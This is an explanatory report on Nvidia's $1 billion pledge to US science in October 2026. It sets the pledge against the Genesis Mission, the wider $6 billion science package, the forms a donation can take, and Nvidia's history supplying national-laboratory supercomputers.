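# Nvidia's $1 billion pledge to US science, October 2026

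## What Nvidia announced on October 8, 2026

On October 8, 2026, the American chip company Nvidia promised support that it values at $1 billion for scientific research in the United States over the next five years. It made the promise at "Science: A New Golden Age", a summit of US officials, industry leaders and scientists in Washington. Constantin reported in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (2026) that the company particularly wants to strengthen quantum computing, healthcare and energy security.

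The Trump administration announced more than $6 billion in science initiatives the same day (Edwards, *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the summit as the launch of the most ambitious set of science initiatives this century. NASA (2026) added two initiatives in science and technology, and the president presented medals (White House, *President Trump Presents National Medals of Science and National Medals of Technology*, 2026). Constantin notes that Nvidia calls itself a leading industry partner in the Genesis Mission, the federal programme for speeding up research with AI. A promise made at such an event is partly publicity, which doesn't discredit it but is a reason to read its wording closely.

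### The three uses

Nvidia said the $1 billion will support research at American universities, fund quantum computing in the United States, and back cloud providers (companies that rent out computers over a network) that serve government needs. It did not publish how the money will be split among these uses, and Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*, also found no itemised account of the total. The announcement is equally consistent with universities receiving $50 million or $900 million.

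It is also unclear what form the help will take for each use. *英伟达拟5年投入10亿美元，推动美国“超级智能”科研，布局量子计算、医疗和能源安全*, by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site, has the most specific wording on the university part, which it describes as helping institutions get access to computing and AI infrastructure. If that description is right, a university would mainly receive time on machines and would still have to find money for the salaries of the people who use them.

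A quantum computer calculates with the quantum states of objects such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, and in principle it could solve certain problems much faster than any ordinary computer. "Funding" the field might mean giving grants to physicists, or it might mean buying shares in start-ups, which Nvidia would then partly own.

Cloud providers are the odd item on the list because they are businesses, and many of them buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could support them with discounts, loans, early deliveries or engineers' time, but scientists would benefit only to the extent that the providers passed that support on.

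Nvidia also said it is collaborating on several of the Phase II awards, the Genesis Mission's larger second-stage grants, in fields that include quantum computing, fusion and microelectronics. It invited scientists to work with it on research using its computers. Constantin reports both alongside the three uses and gives no dollar figure for either.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, described the purpose in grander terms, saying in a statement that the company is "putting advanced Super Intelligence in the hands of America's scientists" to speed up discoveries in medicine, energy and materials. He also connected the science with industry and jobs, and twice mentioned national leadership. His statement includes materials where the list of fields has quantum computing, a small difference that suggests neither list is a budget. Huang called the whole sum an "investment",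 but companies use that word for gifts, share purchases and spending on their own products, so it doesn't show what form the money will take.

Spread evenly over five years, the pledge would come to $200 million a year, a little over 1% of the $17.1 billion Nvidia says it spent on research and development in its 2026 fiscal year. The comparison is rough because the pledge may include equipment valued at the price Nvidia would have charged for it, while research spending is money the company paid out.

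### What Nvidia sells, and why scientists want it

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once. An ordinary computer's central processor has relatively few powerful cores, each suited to working through long, varied lists of instructions. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to many numbers at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for video games, where the computer has to calculate the colour of millions of dots and can mostly treat each one separately.

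Many scientific computations apply the same formula to many different sets of numbers. A weather forecasting program, for example, divides the atmosphere into boxes and, for each small step of time, updates the temperature, pressure and wind in every box from the values in the boxes around it. Simulations of a hot gas in a fusion device or of atoms in a metal work similarly. AI models suit the chip even better, because training and running them consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns produces *n*² entries, and the chip can calculate each one without waiting for the others.

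The part of a program that has to run step by step limits how much a GPU can speed it up. If a share *p* of the running time comes from work the chip can do in parallel, the program can run at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast, however many arithmetic units the chip has. That limit is 10 times when *p* is 90% and 100 times when *p* is 99%. Donated GPUs may therefore help one research group a great deal and another, with older or more tangled code, very little.

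Simulations often store each number in 64 binary digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI models can use 16 binary digits, 8 or fewer, and chip designers have put most of their recent effort into these less precise calculations. So a chip's advertised speed for AI can be many times its speed in a physicist's traditional simulation.

Around the chip Nvidia sells much else: complete computers, the networks that join thousands of GPUs into one machine, and software. A supercomputer planned for Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico shows how the pieces go together. Nvidia is to supply both its Vera Rubin chips and a network by the name of Quantum-X800, for simulations in fields such as materials science and climate modelling. (The network is conventional equipment. The name has nothing to do with quantum computing, which is worth knowing when one reads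 about a pledge that does.)

The most important piece of software is CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Before CUDA appeared in 2007, scientists who wanted to use a graphics chip had to express their problem as a drawing task. CUDA let them program the chip directly, and Nvidia and others have since built large libraries of ready-made routines for it. But CUDA programs run on Nvidia's chips. A group that wants to switch to a competitor's chips must translate or rewrite its code, then check that the results still match. Gifts of training and software therefore help researchers, and also make them somewhat more likely to keep using Nvidia.

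### The laboratories and the White House science office

The announcement also involves two public institutions. The 17 national laboratories belong to the Department of Energy and include Argonne near Chicago, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Los Alamos. Contractors, often universities or groups of companies, run nearly all of them for the department. Some work on nuclear weapons, and many do open research in physics, chemistry, biology and energy. They also have equipment that no single university could afford, such as X-ray sources and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and outside scientists can apply for time on it.

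The laboratories are central to the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), issued when the programme began, directs the Secretary of Energy to use them to bring together researchers, computers and scientific data in one system. *White House Orders AI for Science* lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic among the private partners, which are to help train models on federal data and use AI to design and run experiments. Nvidia offered to help build the combined system.

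But funding the laboratories is not one of the three uses of the $1 billion. They may receive some of the quantum money, as well as computing from a cloud provider that works for the department. Nvidia did not announce $1 billion of new machines for Argonne and Los Alamos.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is a small White House office that advises the president on science and tries to coordinate research across agencies. It awards very little research money itself. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, it coordinates that programme across the government. OSTP used the October summit, where Nvidia made its pledge, to mark the programme's expansion. Because it both coordinates and promotes the programme, it has some reason to want Nvidia to keep the pledge, and perhaps less reason to say so if Nvidia does not.

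### Cash, compute credits and other gifts in kind

A company can give $1 billion to science in several ways, and they are worth different amounts to the people who receive them.

Cash is the most flexible form of donation. A laboratory can spend it on a postdoctoral researcher, a microscope, an electricity bill or a competitor's chips. The donor may attach conditions, but both sides can record its value in their accounts without dispute.

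An in-kind contribution is a gift of goods, services or staff time instead of money. Nvidia might deliver servers, give away software licences or lend engineers to help a research group adapt its code. The donor usually sets the monetary value of the gift. The recipient may also take on costs, because a donated server needs space, power, cooling and a person to look after it.

A compute credit is a type of in-kind contribution that gives the holder a prepaid right to use a provider's computers or AI models, up to a set dollar value. If renting one GPU for one hour cost $3, for example, a $1 million credit would buy about 333,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 38 GPUs day and night for a year. Credits may be exactly what a group short of computing needs, but they will not pay the student who prepares the data, and unused credits commonly expire on a set date.

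Gifts often mix these forms. In August 2025 Nvidia joined the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university research outside medicine, in backing a project at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that builds open AI models for scientists. Nextgov's *NVIDIA, NSF join forces with nonprofit to bring AI to scientific research* (2025) reported that Nvidia would provide its HGX B300 computer systems and its AI Enterprise software in addition to $77 million. That announcement included the recipient, purpose, products and sum of money. The October 2026 pledge is roughly thirteen times as large, but Nvidia described it in much less detail.

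dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA Commits $1 Bln To Advance U.S. Science Over Five Years* (2026) refers to "commitments valued at $1 billion". Nvidia would have little need for the words "valued at" if it planned to give the full amount in cash. The phrase does not prove that the pledge is mostly equipment and computing time, but that is the natural first guess because Nvidia makes its money from computing equipment.

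### "Super intelligence"

Huang's promise of "advanced Super Intelligence" may startle readers who know the word from debates about the future of AI, where it usually means an intellect that exceeds human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes AI executive Guy Zidkia, who defines it as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had something similar in mind when he recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and that leaders must not hand society over to it (Giella, 2026).

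The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. On September 29, nine days before the summit, the president signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It makes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the government's preferred name for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order covers websites, reports and policy papers but leaves the wording of existing laws unchanged (Free Press Journal, 2026, *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*). It did not settle the term's legal meaning, but gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). In early December, a week after that deadline, Giella found that some agencies were still writing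 "AI".

The change of term from "AI" to "super intelligence" altered little about the Genesis Mission. In July, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) called the programme a national effort "to harness AI for science". By October the government was describing the same programme in terms of super intelligence. Nvidia followed the government's usage, and its "super intelligence infrastructure" is best read as GPUs, networks, software and AI models of the kind it already supplies. The pledge does not depend on whether any of today's models are super intelligent in the older sense. The rest of this report uses "super intelligence" only where the administration or Nvidia does, and "AI" otherwise.

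### What a reader needs to find out

The announcement gives a total, a period, some fields and three broad uses. To judge the pledge, one has to answer five further questions.

1. What did Nvidia promise? A promise that anyone can hold the company to needs recipients, amounts and dates, and it matters how much of the $1 billion Nvidia had already planned or announced.
2. What is it worth? The answer turns on the mix of cash, credits and equipment, and on the prices that Nvidia uses to reach its total.
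3. What research could it support? More computing helps most where computing is what holds the work back. In medicine the slow step may be a clinical trial, and in quantum computing it may be the hardware itself.
4. Who benefits? Scientists may, and so may universities, cloud providers and the government. Nvidia may as well, if the pledge brings it customers or trains people on its software.
5. Does Nvidia deliver? Five years from the summit is October 2031, well after the present administration leaves office in January 2029, so somebody else will have to keep count.

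## The Genesis Mission and the October science package

When Nvidia made its pledge, the Genesis Mission was less than eleven months old. President Trump created the programme on November 24, 2025, by signing Executive Order 14363 (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The order could direct federal agencies but not fund them, because only Congress can appropriate money. The programme has therefore depended on the agencies' existing budgets, later appropriations and contributions from outside the government.

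### The order and the platform

The order's six priority fields are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors and microelectronics. Tech Policy Press reported in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* that the order gives "general leadership" to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and makes Energy Secretary Chris Wright responsible for carrying out the programme. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, directs the programme, according to the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

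The department's main task was to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI models and scientific datasets. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) uses the phrase "closed-loop AI experimentation platform". For example, a team looking for an alloy that stays strong at high temperatures could use a model trained on earlier measurements to predict promising mixtures. A robotic laboratory would make and test some of them, and the results would go back into the training data, which should improve the next predictions. This loop saves a lot of time when a test takes an hour, but much less when it takes six months. Nvidia's chips can speed up the prediction, but somebody still has to pay for the robots, samples and instruments.

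The order also set deadlines (American Nuclear Society, *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*, 2025). The department had 120 days, until late March 2026, to plan how to bring in datasets from universities, companies and other agencies. It had 240 days to review what robotic laboratories could do, and 270 days, until August 21, to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one problem. In December 2025, the department announced more than $320 million to begin building the platform, partly from the tax and spending law that the administration calls the Working Families Tax Cut (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025).

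The programme's overall goal is less clear. On the day of the order, the Department of Energy (2025) pledged to double the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering within a decade. By July 2026 the White House was describing the goal as doubling the country's research output. A country can double its output by doubling its spending, whereas productivity is output per dollar or per researcher. Scientists have no agreed measure of either, since counts of papers and patents are easy to inflate. In October the department started an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, to advance the goal (Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026)). Until the department settles on a measure and a starting point, nobody can credit the programme, or a company that supports it, with any part of the doubling.

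### The challenges

The National Science and Technology Challenges are the problems the government has chosen for the programme. The department released 26 of them in February 2026, according to Skinner (2026). In July the White House described 18 challenges in health, energy, infrastructure, manufacturing, basic science and national security for the wider group of agencies that had joined by then.

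Most of the projects combine one agency's data with another's computers. The Department of Veterans Affairs is to combine its health records with genetic data from the Million Veteran Program, and use the Energy Department's supercomputers to train models that detect disease earlier. NASA has more than 150 petabytes (150 million gigabytes) of observations from telescopes and spacecraft, which it and the Energy Department want to search for discoveries that people have missed. Putting the records into a consistent form and protecting patients' privacy may take longer than the computing.

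Three of the 18 challenges involve nuclear weapons or the tracing of nuclear material. One of these is to shorten the time it takes to design, test and certify weapon components. Huang mentioned medicine, energy and materials in his statement about the pledge, but because Nvidia supplies the whole programme, it may be supplying this work too.

### Grants in two sizes

On March 17, 2026, the Department of Energy invited research teams to apply for a total of $293 million. *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the terms. Phase I awards are $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, enough for a small team to show that a method works. Phase II awards are $6 million to $15 million over three years. Teams could apply directly for either, and those that succeed in Phase I may compete for Phase II in later rounds.

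The Department of Energy requires every Phase II team to include at least one national laboratory and at least one company. It encouraged smaller teams to find an industry partner but did not require one, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Nvidia says it is collaborating on several Phase II awards, but since each of those teams had to include a company, its participation may or may not involve a gift.

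The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 applications (UT Austin's *Department of Energy's New AI-for-Science 'Genesis Mission' Awards Funding*). On July 22 it selected 278, or about one in 18. Universities lead 168 of these projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Though companies lead few projects, they are the largest group of participants, with 157 compared with 142 universities.

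The successful teams get money and access to the platform, which includes supercomputer time, tools for building AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), and models and software from the programme's industry partners. So companies were already supplying researchers with tools before the October pledges. The department warned that selection does not commit it to pay, because it still has to negotiate each award and may cancel.

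The largest July award is $60 million over three years for Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory that aims to halve the time it takes to develop reactors and the cost of operating them. ANS's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* identifies it as a Phase II award, although the sum is four times the maximum in the March call. ANS also noted that the department gave no dollar total for the 278 projects.

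### The Consortium

The department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to bring together the government and its outside partners. Companies and other members join working groups, share expertise and offer tools. Wilkinson reports that the Consortium's membership has kept growing as more agencies have entered the programme. The White House counts Nvidia's $1 billion as a contribution to the Consortium.

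The department awards Phase II grants by publishing a call, having reviewers compare the applications and naming the winners. A company that offers credits through the Consortium instead starts with what it has to give, and somebody must then match the offer with scientists who can use it. A group that needs a particular chip or model may therefore find that the credits on offer are for something else.

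The Department of Energy had already announced more than $800 million in partner commitments to the Genesis Mission before the October pledges. It did so on the day it selected the 278 projects, according to its page on the programme.

### July: more agencies and $5 billion

The programme grew well beyond the Energy Department over two days in July. On July 21 Kratsios published a report to the president called *Science: A New Golden Age*, which gave the October summit its name. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) presents it as the first comprehensive rethinking of American science since Vannevar Bush's *Science: The Endless Frontier*. Bush, who had directed wartime research, argued in 1945 that the government should pay for basic science in peacetime too, and Congress created the National Science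 Foundation five years later. Kratsios's report recommends ambitious national missions, foundations for research with AI, and better access to equipment. Skinner reads it as mostly a plan for using AI to outcompete China.

On July 22 Kratsios announced that more than 15 agencies would take part in the Genesis Mission, with over $5 billion in federal commitments. The agencies are to contribute grants, datasets and research facilities, and use the Energy Department's platform instead of building their own.

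Only some of the $5 billion is easy to trace. *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026) lists three items from the National Science Foundation: $380 million for 20 automated laboratories, more than $80 million for data systems and up to $100 million for datasets that AI can use. The Department of War expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and over $1.3 billion in 2027. These five figures total about $2.1 billion, well over half of which the military planned for a fiscal year that had not begun. According to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026), the expansion came as overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

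The $5 billion makes sense as the total for all the agencies, which is how the White House presents it. Skinner wrote that the 278 projects would share up to that amount, but under the department's own limits they could receive at most about $4.2 billion, with $60 million for Prometheus and $15 million for each of the other 277. Many of the awards are far smaller than $15 million.

### The portfolio in October

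At the October 8 summit the department added six Phase I awards and 12 Phase II awards. The Phase II awards total $159 million, an average of $13.25 million each, which is near the top of the range. Universities, national laboratories and at least one company lead the teams, which are working on problems from fusion to particle physics.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first-year portfolio at 297 projects. The 278 projects from July and the 18 from October add up to 296, and the department does not explain the difference.

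The portfolio will probably cost at least roughly $361 million. The 12 new Phase II awards and Prometheus come to $219 million, and the other 284 projects add at least $142 million if each receives at least $500,000. The total exceeds the $293 million the department offered in March, and any other Phase II awards from July would raise it further. The stated value of Nvidia's pledge is nearly three times this minimum. If what the company delivers is useful and worth close to $1 billion, it could make a large difference to a programme with grants on this scale.

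### What is in the "more than $6 billion"

The White House total combines commitments from federal agencies, companies, universities and philanthropic organisations, according to Edwards. *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, has the fullest list of dollar amounts. The table includes the items with a stated amount.

| Item | Stated value | Who pays |
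|---|---|---|
| AI tools and compute credits for the Genesis Mission Consortium | $2.4 billion | Eleven companies |
| Virtual Biology Initiative | $1.8 billion | Biohub, the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health, Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta |
| Scientific computing and training in Georgia | $1 billion | Universities, companies and the state of Georgia |
| X-Labs Consortium | More than $310 million | Companies and philanthropies |
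| Competition to build a fault-tolerant quantum computer | $215 million | Energy Department |
| Scientific instruments and automated laboratories | More than $100 million | National Science Foundation and Energy Department |
| Genesis Mission Fellowship for doctoral students | $100 million | Payer not named |
| **Sum of these items** | **About $5.9 billion** | |

The sum falls slightly short of $6 billion. Several smaller items could close the gap, including the $159 million in Phase II awards and $96 million that the Energy Department gave to 67 early-career scientists. Neither Edwards nor IANS reports how the White House reached its total, so it is unclear which of these it counted. These accounts give no dollar figures for other parts of the package, such as a computing consortium of more than 14 universities in ten states, and NASA's plans for a nuclear-powered spacecraft and a reactor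 on the Moon.

About three-quarters of the $5.9 billion comes from outside the federal government. The largest part is the companies' tools and credits, followed by the Georgia money, which the state shares with universities and industry. The federal items total roughly $1.4 billion, if the fellowship is federal money. IANS reports that Kratsios called October 8 the most transformative day for American science since the reshaping of federal research after the Second World War. After that war, though, Congress created a permanent agency with its own annual budget. Most of the October package is promises by companies, universities and donors, which they would have to renew.

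The biology item shows how the total can mix old money with new. The Virtual Biology Initiative aims to produce open data for AI models that predict how cells respond to, say, a drug. Its $1.8 billion has four parts, according to Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026):

- $500 million from Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation, which it had committed when the initiative began in April 2026;
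- more than $500 million from the Energy Department over five years, for measurement, modelling and computing;
- more than $500 million from the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, which describes earlier spending on datasets that it will now contribute;
- $300 million from Google DeepMind, the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs and Meta together.

So at least $1 billion of the $1.8 billion was in place before the summit. The datasets may be very valuable to biologists, but the government did not provide another $500 million for them in October. The Energy Department had already launched the quantum competition on September 17. Without these two sums, the items in the table total about $4.7 billion, half of it from company pledges.

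Nvidia is also due to support the biology initiative with computing infrastructure, specialised software and technical expertise. Biohub does not put a dollar value on this support, which may be part of Nvidia's $1 billion pledge or separate from it.

The items also cover different periods. Nvidia's pledge and the Energy Department's biology funding run for five years, but the National Institutes of Health has already spent its share, so dividing $6 billion by five would give a meaningless annual figure.

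### The eleven companies

The company pledges, at least, add up exactly. Edwards gives the full list, and the eleven amounts come to $2.4 billion.

| Company | Main business | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GPUs, networks and software | $1 billion |
| AMD | GPUs and other processors | $500 million |
| OpenAI | AI models | $200 million |
| Anthropic | AI models | $150 million |
| Google | AI models and cloud computing | $150 million |
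| AMP | Technology infrastructure | $100 million |
| Emerald AI | Software for managing data centres' use of power | $100 million |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Cloud computing | $50 million |
| Armada | Portable data centres | $50 million |
| Crusoe | AI data centres | $50 million |
| Micron | Memory chips | $50 million |

Nvidia accounts for 42% of the total and, together with AMD, its main competitor in GPUs, for almost 63%. Having both on the list gives researchers some protection, because a laboratory whose code runs on AMD's chips would have little use for Nvidia's gift. Most of the amounts are likely to be targets, with the details to be decided later, because they are round numbers and companies that had already listed equipment and recipients would probably have arrived at less tidy ones.

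Amazon Web Services announced "up to" $50 million in cloud credits, and the White House total includes the full amount. If scientists claim only half of those credits, the company will have provided $25 million and still have met its pledge. The same could happen with any other pledge made in credits.

Edwards and Wilkinson both report that the $2.4 billion consists of AI tools and compute credits for the Consortium. This fits the guess that Nvidia will give little of its $1 billion in cash, but it fits less well with the three uses Nvidia named. A university can use compute credits, but a start-up building a quantum computer also needs refrigerators, lasers and engineers. It is also unclear whether a university must belong to the Consortium, or to one of the 297 project teams, to receive any of Nvidia's help.

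## Nvidia's two decades with US national laboratories

Nvidia was supplying the national laboratories, mostly through sales, long before the Genesis Mission began. The laboratories bought its GPUs for their largest machines in the 2010s, chose competitors' chips for the next generation, and returned to Nvidia in 2025. A gift would have to improve on what they already get from the company as customers.

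### Titan and the case for GPUs

Scientists at the laboratories began testing graphics chips soon after CUDA appeared in 2007. In 2010 Oak Ridge, Georgia Tech and the University of Tennessee installed the first part of Keeneland, an experimental machine with 360 Nvidia GPUs. The National Science Foundation paid for it so researchers could find out which of their programs would run faster on GPUs.

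Electricity use was the main reason to switch to GPUs. Until the mid-2000s, chip makers could make each generation of processor core faster without much increasing the power it drew. After that, a laboratory that wanted far more computing had to buy far more cores, and its power bill rose with them. A GPU uses less of its power to manage instructions and more to do arithmetic than a CPU does, so it performs more calculations per watt.

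Oak Ridge used this on a large scale in 2012, when it replaced its Jaguar supercomputer with Titan. Each of Titan's 18,688 nodes, the separate computers networked together to form it, paired an AMD processor with an Nvidia GPU. Titan reached 17.6 petaflops, or 17.6 million billion calculations a second, on Linpack, the test behind the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. It ranked first, running roughly ten times as fast as Jaguar while using about a fifth more electricity.

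### What the laboratories had to rewrite

Programs written for Jaguar could run on Titan but would have left the GPUs idle. The processor and the GPU had separate memories, joined by a fairly slow connection. If a program sent every small calculation to the GPU and fetched the answer, copying the data could take more time than the GPU saved.

Programmers therefore had to find the loops that took most of the running time, split them into thousands of independent pieces, and keep the data in the GPU's memory for as long as possible. Oak Ridge set up a centre for this work, where its scientists worked with engineers from Nvidia and Cray, the company that built Titan. They began with six codes, and the laboratory estimated that each took one to three person-years. It also estimated that 70 to 80% of that time went into restructuring the code, whichever programming method the team chose. Some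 of the restructured codes also ran faster on ordinary processors, so some of the work was not specific to GPUs.

One of the six, WL-LSMS, simulates how the magnetism of a metal changes with temperature. It proposes a direction for each atom's magnetic moment, calculates the energy of that arrangement, accepts or rejects it, and repeats this many times. The energy calculation takes most of the time. For each atom, the code works out how electrons scatter off it and its neighbours, which largely means multiplying and inverting matrices. GPUs are very good at this, and the calculations for different atoms can mostly run on different nodes.

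Oak Ridge ran the same problem, with 1,024 iron atoms in each sample, on almost all of Titan's nodes, first with the CPUs alone and then with the GPUs as well. The second run was 8.6 times as fast and used about 3,500 kilowatt-hours instead of 25,700. For that speedup, the GPUs must have taken over work that accounted for at least about 88% of the original running time (1 − 1/8.6).

But the figure of 8.6 overstates the GPU's advantage, because a laboratory without GPUs would buy a second processor for each node rather than leave half of it empty. When Oak Ridge made that comparison, using a Cray machine with two AMD processors in each node, the advantage fell to about 3.8. S3D, a combustion code, gained only about a factor of two. Companies tend to quote the larger kind of figure, so it's worth checking what they compared the GPU with.

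### From Summit to Venado

In 2018 IBM delivered Summit to Oak Ridge and Sierra to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons. Each Summit node had six GPUs, compared with one in Titan, and Nvidia had designed a much faster connection between the GPUs and the processors. Summit's GPUs were Nvidia's first with special circuits for AI arithmetic. Scientists soon used Summit to train AI models as well as run simulations.

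| Machine | Laboratory | Start | Nvidia GPUs | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | Oak Ridge | 2012 | 18,688 | Open science |
| Summit | Oak Ridge | 2018 | 27,648 | Open science and AI |
| Sierra | Lawrence Livermore | 2018 | 17,280 | Nuclear weapons simulation |
| Perlmutter | Lawrence Berkeley | 2021 | 7,168 after expansion | Broad range of energy and basic research |
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2024 | 2,560 | Simulation and AI, at first unclassified |

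Perlmutter has fewer GPUs than Summit had but serves far more people. The Department of Energy's 2027 budget request for *Advanced Scientific Computing Research* lists about 11,000 users at the Berkeley computing centre and fewer than 2,000 at Oak Ridge's. Nvidia supplied both of the main chips in Venado, whose GPUs share a module with a processor the company also designed. Oak Ridge switched off Titan in 2019 and Summit in 2024, while Perlmutter remains in full operation.

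### How a laboratory buys a supercomputer

A supercomputer takes about five years to plan, order and install, so a laboratory usually orders chips that do not yet exist. The Department of Energy must first agree that the laboratory needs the machine, and later approve a cost, specification and schedule. Competing companies then say how fast their proposed machines will run the laboratory's test programs.

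The national laboratories often buy supercomputers together. Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore issued the joint call for bids that led to Summit and Sierra, which let them share the work of judging bids and gave them more bargaining power. In 2014 the Department of Energy announced $325 million for the two machines. IBM led the winning bid and Nvidia supplied the GPUs. Argonne chose Intel because the department wanted Oak Ridge and Argonne to have different designs. The department still follows that policy, partly to limit the damage if one company's technology fails.

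The laboratories also pay companies to develop technology before they buy it. In 2017 the department awarded $258 million over three years to six companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel, for research towards the next generation of machines. The companies had to cover at least 40% of the total cost, bringing the total to at least $430 million. They could use what they learned in products for other customers. The department regards this as one of the benefits, arguing in its budget request that such investments reduce vendors' risk and help them start product lines for larger markets.

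When the machine arrives, the laboratory tests it before accepting it. Staff check that every part works and programs give correct answers at the speeds the company promised. Then they run a heavy mix of work for days or weeks and count the failures. Titan topped the TOP500 in November 2012 but did not pass these tests until June 2013. Excess gold on some of its connectors had made the solder brittle, and Cray had to repair them. Oak Ridge could insist on the repairs because it was the customer. A university that receives free servers or credits has much less leverage if they arrive late or work badly.

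Scientists apply for time on the finished machines, and reviewers compare the applications. In 2025, applicants to the main competition for the Oak Ridge and Argonne machines asked for three times the available time, and requests at Berkeley exceed capacity by three to ten times every year. Scientists would quickly put useful extra computing to work, which is one of the better arguments for a pledge like Nvidia's.

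### The machines Nvidia did not win

The first three exascale computers in the United States contained no Nvidia GPUs. An exascale computer performs at least a billion billion calculations a second, about 57 times Titan's speed on Linpack. Oak Ridge's Frontier, which reached exascale in 2022, uses AMD's chips, and Argonne's Aurora uses Intel's. AMD also built Livermore's El Capitan with the computer maker HPE, which ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer when SiliconANGLE (2025) described it.

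Many teams had to adapt code they had written with CUDA, but the laboratories decided the competitors' machines were worth the effort. AMD's chips are in more than 40% of the machines on the November 2026 TOP500 list, Roach (2026) reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. So the laboratories have a real alternative to Nvidia, even if changing supplier takes years of programmers' time.

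### The return from 2025

Nvidia began its return to the largest laboratory systems in May 2025, when the department announced Doudna, the successor to Perlmutter at Berkeley. Dell is building it around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. It is an ordinary purchase, made through the process described above.

On October 28, 2025, at its conference in Washington, Nvidia announced seven more systems at two laboratories. Los Alamos had selected Vera Rubin for its Mission and Vision systems, which HPE will build. The laboratory will run classified applications on Mission and use Vision for unclassified research, according to NVIDIA (2025).

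The other five were for Argonne. Solstice was to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, more than three and a half times as many GPUs as Summit, and Equinox was to have 10,000. The three smaller machines have more specific jobs. Minerva and Tara will mainly run already trained AI models, and Janus will help train people to use AI and supercomputers, according to ALCF's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*.

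NVIDIA (2025) gave Solstice and Equinox a combined "AI performance" of 2,200 exaflops. This can't be compared directly with Frontier's figure of a little over one exaflop, which counts calculations on numbers with 64 binary digits, the kind many simulations need. Nvidia's figure works out at 20 petaflops for each of the machines' 110,000 GPUs, which matches a Blackwell chip's top speed on numbers with only 4 binary digits. With 64 digits, the same chip manages roughly 40 teraflops (40 trillion calculations a second), so 110,000 of them would reach about 4.4 exaflops. The machines would still be very large by that measure, but their combined performance would be 1/500 of Nvidia's figure.

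### Who pays for Solstice, and who may use it

Solstice and Equinox are part of what the Department of Energy calls a public-private partnership with Nvidia and Oracle, a cloud and database company, rather than an ordinary purchase. The first of the partnership's three phases gives researchers immediate access to Nvidia GPUs in Oracle's cloud. Equinox follows, then Solstice. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes the model as "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry".

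The clearest account of such a deal concerns Nvidia's competitor AMD. The day before Solstice was announced, the department announced two AMD machines at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery. An official told Reuters that the department would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power (Cherney (2025), in *Exclusive-US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership*). The official expected many more partnerships of this type. In a quote published by Oak Ridge's computing centre, OLCF (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright presented only Lux as the new kind of partnership and Discovery as a competitive purchase.

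If Solstice works the same way, Nvidia and Oracle will put up most of the hardware, and the government will supply the site and much of the running cost. But the government may also pay for some of the equipment. The Department of Energy requested $1.2 billion in fiscal year 2027 for a new office that oversees the Genesis Mission, and the department's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum* lists "the acquisition of supercomputers" among the uses. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) linked the money to Lux, Equinox and Solstice, and reported that it would come from funds Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects. The White House budget instead mentions seven supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, which matches the total if Argonne's three smaller machines and Discovery are added to those three.

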